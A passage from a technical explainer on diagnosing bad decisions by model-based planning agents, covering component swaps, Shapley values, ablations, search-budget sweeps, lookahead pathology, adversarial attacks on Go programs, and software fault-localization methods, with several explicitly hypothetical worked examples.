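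A new score can also help for an unexpected reason. The graph cost penalizes predictions that look unlike any training image, so its benefit might have come only from protecting the agent against its predictor's mistakes. To test this, the researchers kept the penalty but replaced the path lengths with straight-line distances. Success on TwoRoom's distant goals rose from 27.3% to 41.3%. The full graph cost reached 94.6%, so most of the gain came from the path lengths.

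In their simulator test, Alrasheed and colleagues changed two components at once by using both real outcomes and true distances. The test shows the combined effect of these changes but not how much each contributes.

Auditors can also replace only part of a component's output. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split prediction errors into an error in the average outcome of all candidates and errors in how each candidate differs from that average. They tested four types of world model on four tasks, with 256 start states per task and 300 candidates per start. The error in the average was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, however, correcting only the differences between candidates gave a better ranking than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. As noted earlier, an error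 shared by all candidates needn't change the choice, so an auditor who repairs the largest error first may not repair the one that caused the bad decision.

### Dividing the gain among three components

With three components, each either original or replaced, there are eight combinations to test. Suppose an auditor has replacements for an agent's world model (M), value function (V) and search (S), and gets these hypothetical results.

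| Replaced | None | M | V | S | M, V | M, S | V, S | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 38% | 50% | 45% | 70% | 55% | 60% | 90% |

Replacing the world model first lowers the score by 2 points, but replacing it last, after the value function and the search, raises it by 30. Depending on the order, the auditor would either clear the world model or call it a major fault.

There are six orders in which to replace the three components. The table shows how many points each component adds when its turn comes.

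| Order | M | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, V, S | −2 | +32 | +20 |
| M, S, V | −2 | +35 | +17 |
| V, M, S | +20 | +10 | +20 |
| V, S, M | +30 | +10 | +10 |
| S, M, V | +10 | +35 | +5 |
| S, V, M | +30 | +15 | +5 |
| Average | +14.3 | +22.8 | +12.8 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The auditor can also calculate them directly from the success rates. M comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second once after V and once after S, so

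M = ⅓ × (0.38 − 0.40) + ⅙ × (0.70 − 0.50) + ⅙ × (0.55 − 0.45) + ⅓ × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.143

In the same way, V = 0.228 and S = 0.128. The three add up to 0.50, the whole gain from 40% to 90%.

Shapley values divide a gain among the components without favoring any order of swapping. A component that never makes a difference gets zero. The values are a reasonable summary for a team that plans to repair everything and wants to know how much each repair contributed.

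Shapley values are less useful for choosing a single repair. If the team can't change the value function, going by Shapley values would mean replacing the world model rather than the search. But replacing only the world model lowers success to 38%, while replacing only the search raises it to 45%.

The Shapley values are averages, so they also don't show how components work together. Replacing M and V separately changes success by −2 and +10 points, or 8 in total, but replacing both gains 30. The extra 22 points are their interaction. The interaction is 12 points for M and S and 5 points for V and S. Replacing all three components gains 50 points, of which the single replacements contribute 13, the pairwise interactions 39, and an effect that appears only when all three are replaced −2. Most of the gain therefore comes from combinations.

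The same thing happens with real results. For TwoRoom's distant goals, the predictor's changes of −5 and +6 points average to a Shapley value of 0.5, compared with 75.5 for the score. This makes the predictor look irrelevant, although replacing it after the score was repaired removed every remaining failure.

When a single failed episode has two faults, each fault gets a value of ½ whether fixing the episode takes both repairs or either one alone. The auditor should therefore report the results for every combination of repairs along with the values.

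Small differences between Shapley values are unreliable unless they are estimated from many episodes. In the invented example, M's value is 1.5 points higher than S's, but with 200 independent episodes per combination, the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 4,000 episodes per combination, or fewer if the results are paired and similar across combinations. The values also apply only to the replacements the auditor chose.

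### When a replacement doesn't fit

A good component can perform badly if it is incompatible with the components around it. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, so the 192 numbers that describe an image may mean something different in each training run. A predictor from a better run would then make bad predictions from the old encoder's output, and the agent would fail for a reason unrelated to the predictor's quality. The auditor can replace the encoder and predictor together, but the result then can't be attributed to either one alone.

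If the auditor retrains the neighboring components to fit the replacement, the swap changes more than one component. A useful control is to retrain them around the original component as well, so that both versions of the agent get the same extra training.

How a planner uses its candidates is also part of the interface. Yin and colleagues tried holding actions in a second planner, which executes its single best-scored candidate instead of an average of good ones. Success rose from 35 to 54 of 96 episodes on Wall but fell from 52 to 34 on Push-T. In a sample of 24 Push-T tasks, 35.4% of the held movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% when CEM held its actions. The executed plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132 and a median real-outcome cost of 0.535. Holding actions made good plans easier to find, but it also made this planner more likely to choose a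 plan whose cost the world model underestimated.

A replacement can also have faults of its own. You et al. repeated their tests with two more training runs and built new graphs for each. One TwoRoom graph contained two connections that passed through the wall. With that graph, the agent reached 69% of the distant goals, compared with 93% to 98% with the other eight graphs. It solved only 16% of the tasks whose shortest path used the false connections. An auditor who had tested only that graph would have underestimated how much a better score could help.

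Sometimes the fault is in how the components fit together. Vesessook and Yang point out that when an agent replans partway through a plan, it scores a state at the end of the plan, which it never directly reaches under that plan. Scoring the state at the point where the agent will replan fixed the failures on Push-T and the ordinary TwoRoom task. A better predictor wouldn't have corrected this mismatch, because the agent would still have scored the wrong moment.

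### Agents with nothing to swap

Some agents plan without separate components. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied runs its three layers three times before each move. It has no explicit world model, no list of candidates and no separate search procedure.

They looked for a plan by training simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes worked on all three layers and did much better than probes that saw only the board. In some examples, the network started with a short route, dropped it when it proved impossible, and formed a longer one. The network seemed to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

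This looks like prediction, evaluation and search, but all three layers contain the plan, and no layer does just one of these jobs. Replacing a layer would change all three jobs at once. The new layer would also be mismatched with the others, because the original layers were trained together.

An auditor can still replace the plan itself, as the researchers did when they altered the network's activity to represent a longer route. If the agent succeeds with a corrected plan, the original plan probably caused the failure. The test doesn't show whether the network formed that plan because it wrongly predicted the effect of a push, overrated the result or never evaluated the alternative.

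## Removing a component or changing the search budget

An auditor who has no better component to swap in can remove the existing one and see how much worse the agent does. Researchers call this an ablation. It measures how much the agent relies on the component, not whether the component is faulty.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks normally and 10% without its world model. It relies on the world model, but the world model may have caused all of its failures in normal use or none of them. An agent may also do well without a faulty component if another can do the same job. Removing a component gives stronger evidence of a fault when the agent does better without it. Even then, the component may work correctly but combine badly with the others, as perfect predictions did with the misleading score on TwoRoom.

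### Choosing a substitute

When the auditor removes a component, something has to replace it so that the agent can still act. Without search, an agent can pick an action at random, look one step ahead, or follow a policy network, which proposes an action directly from the current state. Without a world model, it can assume that nothing will change. A poor substitute makes almost any component look essential, so the auditor should report the substitute along with the result.

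Zhang and Li ran a test on Push-T that amounts to an ablation of the score, with a random choice as the substitute. They executed every plan from the last round of JEPA-WM's search. After the full search of 30 rounds, the top-scored plan and a plan picked at random from that round both succeeded in 66.7% of episodes. The random pick still depended on the score, because CEM had used it to select plans in the 29 earlier rounds, so this result doesn't show that the agent can do without it. After a small search of 5 rounds, the top-scored plan succeeded in 18.1% of episodes and a random one in only 1.8%.

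The result also depends on when the auditor removes the component. If the auditor removes it at decision time, everything the agent has learned stays the same. Removing it before training produces a different agent, whose other components have learned from different experience. To explain a bad decision, it is usually right to remove the component at decision time, because the retrained agent never made that decision.

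### Removing search from MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tried both kinds of removal on MuZero, then one of the strongest planning agents, in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). MuZero uses tree search to choose its actions during training and afterward, and it trains its policy network to imitate the search results.

The researchers ran their tests on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full agent.

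| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy network should imitate | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but not after training | 90.3% |
| Everywhere | 100% |

Whenever the agent acted without search, the policy network chose the action. After normal training, acting without search lowered performance by only about 10 points, because the network had already learned from search. Removing tree search from training as well lowered performance by 53 points. MuZero therefore relied heavily on search during training but, on most tasks, needed it much less afterward. Search at decision time was still crucial in Go and in Acrobot, one of the control tasks. The agent did best on Hero and Minipacman when it used search only to choose actions during training.

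The researchers also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those the policy network suggests. Performance dropped sharply, even when the real simulator made all the predictions. In Sokoban, five steps of breadth-first search try each of the agent's five actions once, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse this way than with the policy network alone.

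The predictions were perfect and the search had tried every action, so the value function must have ranked the actions badly. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that its errors are largest for actions the policy network rarely chooses. MuZero's usual search seldom tries those actions, which hides the errors.

An auditor can use the policy network in the same way on a single decision. If the network alone picks the good action, the search overrode a correct proposal, and the auditor should be able to see why from the logged values and predictions for the two actions. If the network alone also picks the bad action, the search may have failed to correct it or may never have tried the good action.

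### When search does harm

Search can make an agent worse even if its world model and value function are perfect. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simple chain of states. One of the agent's ten actions moves it along the chain toward a reward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. Of the 10ⁿ possible plans with n steps, only one avoids the dead end. A search that tries m random plans finds it with probability

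1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)^m

| Steps per plan | Chance of finding the path with 1,000 plans | Plans needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 30 billion |

A search like CEM wouldn't do much better here. Every plan that ends in the dead end has a value of zero, so CEM can't use the scores to narrow its sampling. But an agent that looks only one step ahead would succeed every time, because the value function is perfect and only one action leads to a state with any value. Removing or shortening the ten-step search would therefore correct the decision.

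The same paper reports experiments with two agents that control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the reward after that. MR.Q also trains a world model, but only to help it learn useful features, and it chooses actions with a policy network. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The table shows results on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000.

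| Task | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁵), MR.Q | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁵), TD-MPC2 | Effect of search on MR.Q | Effect of search on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 2.5 | 21.2 | −28 | +236 |
| Humanoid, running | 4.2 | 9.3 | −96 | +67 |
| Walker, running | 3.0 | 4.4 | −263 | +158 |

Across 12 tasks from this suite, search helped TD-MPC2 on 11 and harmed MR.Q on all 12, although MR.Q's world model was at least about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. On five tasks from another suite, Gym, search harmed each agent on four, though not the same four. The difference in how search affects the two agents therefore depends partly on the tasks.

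Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function, which learns how much reward the policy network would earn. When search chooses the actions during training, the agent gathers little data on the actions the policy network would choose. The value function's estimates for those actions can become too high, with no experience to correct them. The search then favors plans that end in overrated states.

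Their measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q caused it to overestimate values on nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest on Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimates were high on all five tasks where search made it perform worse.

The researchers then trained ten value functions instead of two and used the lowest of the ten estimates. This version of MR.Q, called MRS.Q, also has a few smaller changes. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each row has its own scale.

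| Tasks | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Going back to two value functions lowered MRS.Q's score on Gym by 0.63, most of its 0.87 gain over MR.Q with search. On the Control Suite, doing so lowered the score by only 0.04, out of a 0.16 gain. The smaller changes therefore probably contributed more there, and the evidence that overestimation was the main cause is weaker.

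An ablation alone would have been misleading on Gym, because it would have suggested that the search was faulty. Removing the search from MR.Q raised its score from 0.67 to 1.46, but MRS.Q kept the same search and scored slightly higher than the agent without it, mainly because of a repair to the value function.

### Changing the budget gradually

A budget sweep is a graded ablation in which the auditor reduces or enlarges the search instead of removing it. Zhang and Li compared a search of 320 plans per decision with the full search of 9,000. They also compared an agent that plans once with one that replans after every five elementary actions, six times per episode. They kept the world model and score the same in all comparisons. The table shows success rates for JEPA-WM.

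| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Full search, one plan | Full search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

On Push-T, the small search was at least part of the problem, though this doesn't show that the score was fine. With the larger search, the share of episodes in which the last round contained a successful plan rose from 26.4% to 68.8%, so the small search had often failed to find one.

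In PointMaze, by contrast, even the small search had a successful plan in its last round in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2%. In about a third of episodes, then, the agent found a working plan but ranked a failing one first. The full search raised the share of episodes with a successful plan only slightly, to 91.7%, but a random plan from the last round now succeeded 76.9% of the time, up from 34.0%. The agent did better because more of the final plans worked, so choosing badly among them mattered less.

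Therefore, even if the agent decides well with a larger search budget, the evaluation function may still be flawed, as may the world model whose predictions it scores. A larger search may find a plan so good that even a flawed score ranks it first, or so many good plans that the ranking hardly matters. The agent still overrates the bad plan and may choose it again in the next task. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that quadrupling the search fixed scoring failures about as often as search failures.

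Replanning can hide the same errors by repairing a bad first plan. On PointMaze, success with replanning was about 90% at both budgets. The top-scored plan from a single search succeeded in 56.2% of episodes with the small budget and 75.7% with the full one. Replanning also adds search, since six small searches score 1,920 plans in total. When Zhang and Li gave both versions the same total number of plans on Push-T, planning once solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning solved 52. Replanning's advantage with the small search may come largely from the extra plans.

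For a single bad decision, the auditor can rerun the search from the saved state with, say, 1/4, 1, 4 and 16 times the original budget, using several seeds for each, and measure the predicted cost and the real-outcome cost of the chosen plan. If both fall as the budget grows, the original search was too small. If the predicted cost falls while the real-outcome cost rises, the larger search is finding plans that the agent overrates. If neither changes, the search may be stuck or may already have found the plan the agent scores best.

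### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

In some games, a deeper search leads to worse moves. Researchers discovered this in the 1980s and called it game-tree pathology.

In a hypothetical game, a player chooses between two moves each turn. Exactly one move keeps a winning position won, and a player in a losing position has no good move. An evaluation function labels positions as won or lost and gets each label wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A program in a winning position labels the two positions it can move to, chooses the one labeled won, and guesses if the labels are the same. It picks the right move 90% of the time.

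Now the program looks one turn further and labels the positions after the opponent's replies. After the right move, both replies leave the program winning, but the move looks bad if either position is mislabeled, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. After the wrong move, one reply wins for the opponent. The move looks good only if the program mislabels the position after that reply and labels the other correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The chance of picking the right move is 1 minus the average of these two error rates, or 86%. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

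| Extra turns of lookahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right move | 90% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 64% |

The evaluation function is equally accurate at every depth, but minimax combines more of its errors as the search gets deeper. Real games usually don't show this pathology because neighboring positions tend to have similar values, though researchers have found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports, in a review of earlier work, that the pathology is worst when neighboring positions differ a lot, players have many moves, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct values.

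Changing the evaluation function can be enough to stop deeper search from making a program's choices worse. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first published in 1985, Abramson (2013) ran the same game program with two evaluation functions. One detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the other detected them at various levels. Deeper search made the program's choices worse only with the first.

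But the search can also cause pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested Monte Carlo tree search on artificial games in which they could set how often a suboptimal move loses a winning position. They ran 500 games for each setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 search steps. When every suboptimal move lost a winning position, more search eventually made the choices worse in all the settings they tried. When only half did, the effect almost disappeared.

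Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that more search can worsen decisions even with a perfect evaluation function, if the search explores widely enough. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values it finds below each move. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages converge and the search can no longer tell the moves apart. So if a decision gets worse with more search, something is wrong, but the auditor still has to find out which component is responsible. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against budget before using such an agent widely. Their results come from artificial games, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications of this search.

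### Value errors in Go

In Go, more search corrects some value errors completely and others only in part. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a puzzle in which Black has to save a group of stones. The program's value network rated one position 0.99 for White, close to a certain win. The search gradually corrected the values as it went deeper, and it solved the puzzle for Black. The paper suggests that the network was trained on too few examples of a rare pattern.

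A larger search was much less effective against an error in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. This opponent loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

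| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo used the same value network at every search budget. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of the 50 games played at the largest budget, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense, as well as repeated rounds of training against new opponents and a different type of neural network. Each defended program still lost to newly trained opponents, mostly through variations of the same ring. Because the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is how these programs learn by playing against themselves. In August 2026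 the champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026).

Tseng and colleagues also found that the benefit of more search depends on the form of the attack. One opponent beat the repeatedly trained program in 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Another opponent, using a slightly different ring, still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 steps. A search budget that compensates for one form of a value error may therefore do little against another.

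## Fault-localization methods from software debugging

Swaps and ablations take many reruns, so it helps to know which component to test first. Software engineers have a similar problem when a program with thousands of lines fails some of its tests. They use fault-localization methods to infer from the test results where the mistake probably is. An auditor can apply four of these methods to a planning agent by treating each good decision in the log as a passed test and each bad one as a failed test.

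### Ranking events by how often they accompany failures

Spectrum-based fault localization compares what happened in failed tests with what happened in passed ones. For an ordinary program, it has four steps.

1. Run the tests and record which statements of the program ran in each.
2. For each statement, count the failed tests and the passed tests in which it ran.
3. Turn these counts into a suspiciousness score.
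4. Read the code in order of suspiciousness, starting with the highest score.

Two common formulas for the score are Tarantula and Ochiai:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f and p are the numbers of failed and passed tests in which the statement ran, and F and P are the total numbers of failed and passed tests. Tarantula gives a score of 1 to any statement that ran only in failed tests, while Ochiai also requires that the statement ran in every failed test.

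Suppose an auditor has logged 20 decisions by a planning agent, 8 of them bad. The world model ran in all 20, so the event "the world model ran" has an Ochiai score of 8/√(8 × 20) = 0.63. The other three components also ran in every decision, so they get the same score, and the auditor can't use it to tell them apart. The auditor needs to score events that happen in only some decisions.

| Event | Bad decisions (of 8) | Good decisions (of 12) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
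|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model ran | 8 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The search queried the world model outside its training range | 7 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The action set lacked the expert's action | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The search exhausted its budget | 4 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Ochiai ranks the training-range event first, and Tarantula ranks the missing action first. The missing action can explain at most two of the eight bad decisions, but it may be the best lead for those two. Ochiai ranks it below "the world model ran", an event that occurs in every decision and so can't distinguish bad decisions from good ones. The auditor should leave such events out. It also helps to report the counts with the scores, because the counts show when an event has no association with failure. For example, the search exhausted its budget in half of the bad decisions and half of the good ones.

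Some associations are coincidences. Two decisions picked at random from these 20 would both be bad 15% of the time. Ten picked at random would include at least seven bad ones only 1% of the time, but if the auditor tried 50 unrelated events that each occur in ten decisions, there is about a 39% chance that at least one event would occur in seven or more bad decisions. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the events in advance or by checking the top-ranked one on new decisions. Violations of the rules that auditors write for search trees are good events to test.

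### Why a high score is still a correlation

An event can accompany failures without causing them. In the example, the agent made bad choices in 7 of the 10 decisions where it left the training range and in 1 of the other 10. Suppose the auditor now groups the same decisions by distance to the goal.

| | Outside the training range | Within the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Distant goal | 7 of 7 bad | 1 of 1 bad |
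| Near goal | 0 of 3 bad | 0 of 9 bad |

At either distance, leaving the training range makes no difference. Distant goals probably lead to unusual plans and may also cause bad decisions for another reason, such as a score that stops working at long range. If so, retraining the world model on a wider range of data might not fix the problem.

In *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (2012), Baah analyzed the usual formulas and concluded that they find the parts of a program most associated with failures, not the causes. In *Causal inference for statistical fault localization* (2010), Baah, Podgurski and Harrold had already proposed a correction based on the back-door criterion, a rule that uses a graph of what influences what to determine which other factors to hold fixed. They used a graph of which program statements depend on which others, then fit a linear model to estimate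 how much running a statement changes the chance of failure. They reported that this locates faults significantly better.

For a planning agent, the auditor has to draw the graph, and can hold goal distance fixed only if the log includes it. The comparison also needs enough decisions of each kind. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, point out that causal analysis requires both tests in which a statement ran and tests in which it didn't. Only one decision in the table had a distant goal and stayed within the training range, so the first row is weak evidence. No causal correction can estimate the effect of "the world model ran", because the agent never decided without its world model.

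A yes-or-no event also doesn't record how far outside the training range a query was. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) combines causal estimates based on variables' values with estimates based on true-or-false conditions.

The auditor can avoid much of this problem by causing the events at random. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) did this in *Ranking Policy Decisions* to find which of an agent's decisions matter. When the agent reached a new state, they sometimes replaced its action with a default, such as repeating the previous action. They labeled each run a success or failure according to its total reward, then used Ochiai, Tarantula and two other formulas to rank the states by how much the agent's own choice seemed to matter.

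The ranking was tested by letting the agent choose only in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. In small grid worlds, a pole-balancing task and several Atari games, the agent did about as well as before or slightly worse, often while using the default in 90% of states. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) reports similar performance for a method based on causal effects.

This ranking shows which decisions matter, not which were wrong or which component caused them. But an auditor could randomize components in the same way, for example by tossing a coin before each decision to choose whether to replace the world model with a simulator. Any relationship between goal distance and the replacement would then be due to chance.

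### Changing the code and rerunning the tests

Mutation-based fault localization makes many small changes, called mutations, to a program and reruns the tests after each one. The two best-known versions are MUSE and Metallaxis. MUSE is based on the assumption that mutating a faulty statement will sometimes make failing tests pass, while mutating a correct one will mostly make passing tests fail. Metallaxis is based on the assumption that a mutation of the faulty statement behaves much like the fault, so it mainly affects the tests that already fail.

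Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, give formulas for both. For each mutation:

MUSE value = tests fixed − (all fixes / all breakages) × tests broken

Metallaxis value = failed tests changed / √(F × (failed tests changed + passed tests changed))

"All fixes" and "all breakages" are totals over every mutation in the program. A statement's MUSE score is the average of its mutations' scores, and its Metallaxis score is the maximum.

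For a planning agent, the auditor mutates a component and reruns the logged decisions. The results below are invented and use the same 8 bad and 12 good decisions as before.

| Component and mutation | Bad decisions fixed | Good decisions broken | MUSE value | Metallaxis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model: add noise to predictions | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.14 |
| World model: shrink predicted movements by 10% | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
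| Evaluation function: double the weight of the block | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Evaluation function: halve the weight of the block | 0 | 6 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Search: sample more widely | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Search: sample more narrowly | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The mutations fix 10 bad decisions and break 20 good ones in total, so MUSE multiplies each breakage by 0.5. The evaluation function has the highest score under both methods (0.5 for MUSE and 0.67 for Metallaxis), followed by the search (0 and 0.41) and the world model (−0.5 and 0.32).

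The Metallaxis column counts only changes between success and failure. The original method counts any change in a test's output, which wouldn't work here because almost any mutation alters a planning agent's actions at least slightly. Every mutation would then change all 20 decisions and score 0.63, the same as "the world model ran".

The scores also depend on the mutations the auditor thinks of. Each useless mutation of the evaluation function lowers its MUSE average, and a mutation that fixes a decision may only compensate for a fault elsewhere. For example, doubling the weight of the block might help because the world model underestimates how far the block moves.

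*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) adapts both methods to rank the layers of a neural network. In its example, a two-layer network predicts whether three side lengths form a triangle and gets two of six test cases right. Mutations of the first layer change only answers that were right. Replacing the activation function in the second layer changes three of the four wrong answers and neither of the right ones, so the second layer ranks first. Making this replacement in the program and retraining the network raises its accuracy to 67%.

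The main drawback is the computing time. Pearson and colleagues needed over 100,000 processor-hours to run these methods on 3,390 faults, or about 30 processor-hours per fault, even after they had reduced the running time more than tenfold. For the planning agent above, testing six mutations on each of 20 decisions, with five search seeds per test, takes 600 planning runs.

### Shrinking the failure with delta debugging

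Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, removes parts of a failing case until every remaining part is necessary for the failure. *Causal Testing* (2018) mentions using it to reduce the input that makes a program fail or the set of code changes that broke the program. An auditor can use it to simplify a scene while preserving the agent's bad decision, or to narrow down the changes between a version of the agent that decided well and a later one that didn't.

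To find which changes between two versions matter, the auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Split the changes into two groups and apply each group alone to the old version.
2. If one group is enough to cause the bad decision, discard the rest and start again with that group.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time. If the bad decision remains, discard the group that was left out.
4. If neither works, split the changes into smaller groups and repeat.
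5. Stop when leaving out any single change makes the bad decision disappear.

Suppose there are eight changes, and the bad decision occurs only when change 3, which makes the search sample more narrowly, is combined with change 6, which retrains the world model.

| Changes applied to the old version | Decision | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | good both times | split into pairs |
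| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, then 7–8 | good each time | leave out one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | bad | discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | good | keep 5 and 6 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | bad | discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, then 6 alone | good each time | leave out one change at a time |
| 4, 5, 6 | good | keep 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | bad | discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | bad | discard 5 and stop |

This takes 16 tests, whereas testing every combination of eight changes would take 256. Counterfactual debugging divides an episode's time steps in a similar way, but whether a block is kept depends on its average effect over many combinations, while delta debugging keeps or discards a group after a single result.

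Delta debugging is sensitive to chance when an agent's decisions vary between runs. If changes 3 and 6 together cause the bad decision in only 80% of runs, all four tests that should show it will do so only 41% of the time. A miss can make the procedure run more tests or leave irrelevant changes in the result. Running each test five times and counting it as bad if any run is bad raises the figure to 99.9%, as long as the bad decision never occurs without both changes.

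Some combinations may also fail to run, for example if the retrained world model needs a new encoder. The auditor then has to group these changes. The final set may not be unique, because a different pair of changes could cause the same decision.

*Causal Testing* notes that delta debugging doesn't explain why the code is faulty. The auditor would know that changes 3 and 6 together broke the decision but would still have to find out how they interact. Comparing versions also can't find a fault that was present from the beginning. With four components and one replacement for each, there are only 16 combinations, so the auditor can test them all instead of using delta debugging.

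### Finding the smallest explanation with model-based diagnosis

In model-based diagnosis, the auditor starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works, then looks for sets of faulty components that would explain all the observations. Raymond Reiter developed a general theory of it in 1987, and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published a related method for multiple faults that year.

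1. Describe the correct behavior of each component.
2. Work out what should happen if every component is correct, and compare this with what did happen.
3. For each mismatch, list the components that could have caused it. At least one component on the list must be faulty.
4. Find the sets that include at least one component from every list, and keep only those from which no component can be removed.

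This method can handle the earlier case, in which the search missed the good plan and the world model would have overestimated the plan's cost even if the search had found it.

| Observation | At least one of these is faulty |
|---|---|
| The good plan has a higher predicted cost than the bad plan | world model, evaluation function |
| With perfect predictions, the agent still chooses the bad plan | action abstraction, search, evaluation function |

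Three explanations fit both observations: a fault in the evaluation function alone, in both the world model and the search, or in both the world model and the action abstraction. The auditor can then score the real outcomes with the evaluation function. The good plan scores 0.10 and the bad plan 0.50, where lower is better, so the evaluation function ranks them correctly. The agent's action set also permits the good plan, so the action abstraction isn't at fault. The world model and the search therefore both need repair, which the auditor couldn't have found by swapping one component at a time.

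The explanation with the fewest components was wrong here, and such an explanation isn't always the most probable. De Kleer and Williams used each component's probability of failure to weigh the explanations and choose the next test. Suppose experience suggests that the world model and the search each have a 20% chance of a fault, that the evaluation function and the action abstraction each have a 5% chance, and that faults occur independently. Among these three explanations, the world model and the search together have a probability of 49%, the evaluation function alone 41%, and the world model and the action abstraction together 10%. Scoring the real outcomes is a better next test than checking the permitted actions because it divides the possibilities more evenly.

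*Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024) applies model-based diagnosis to agents whose actions don't have their intended effects. In the paper's example, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, but its command to accelerate left does nothing. The auditor sees the car only at steps 0, 5, 7 and 10. A simulation of a healthy car matches the observation at step 5 but not at step 7, so the fault must have first affected the car between those steps.

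An auditor who also has a list of possible faults can make a more specific diagnosis. Natan and colleagues simulated the car with each of three faults. One simulation failed to match the observations at step 5 and another at step 7, which left only the correct fault. They proved that this method returns every listed fault that fits the observations and no others. Their experiments, on four simple tasks, measured only how long the calculation takes.

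The proof assumes a deterministic agent and environment, and a single fault that always acts in the same way. A short-circuited engine might fit these assumptions, but a world model that is wrong only in certain states would look like an intermittent fault. Natan and colleagues note that with intermittent faults, the number of possible histories can double with every action.

### Do the rankings find real faults?

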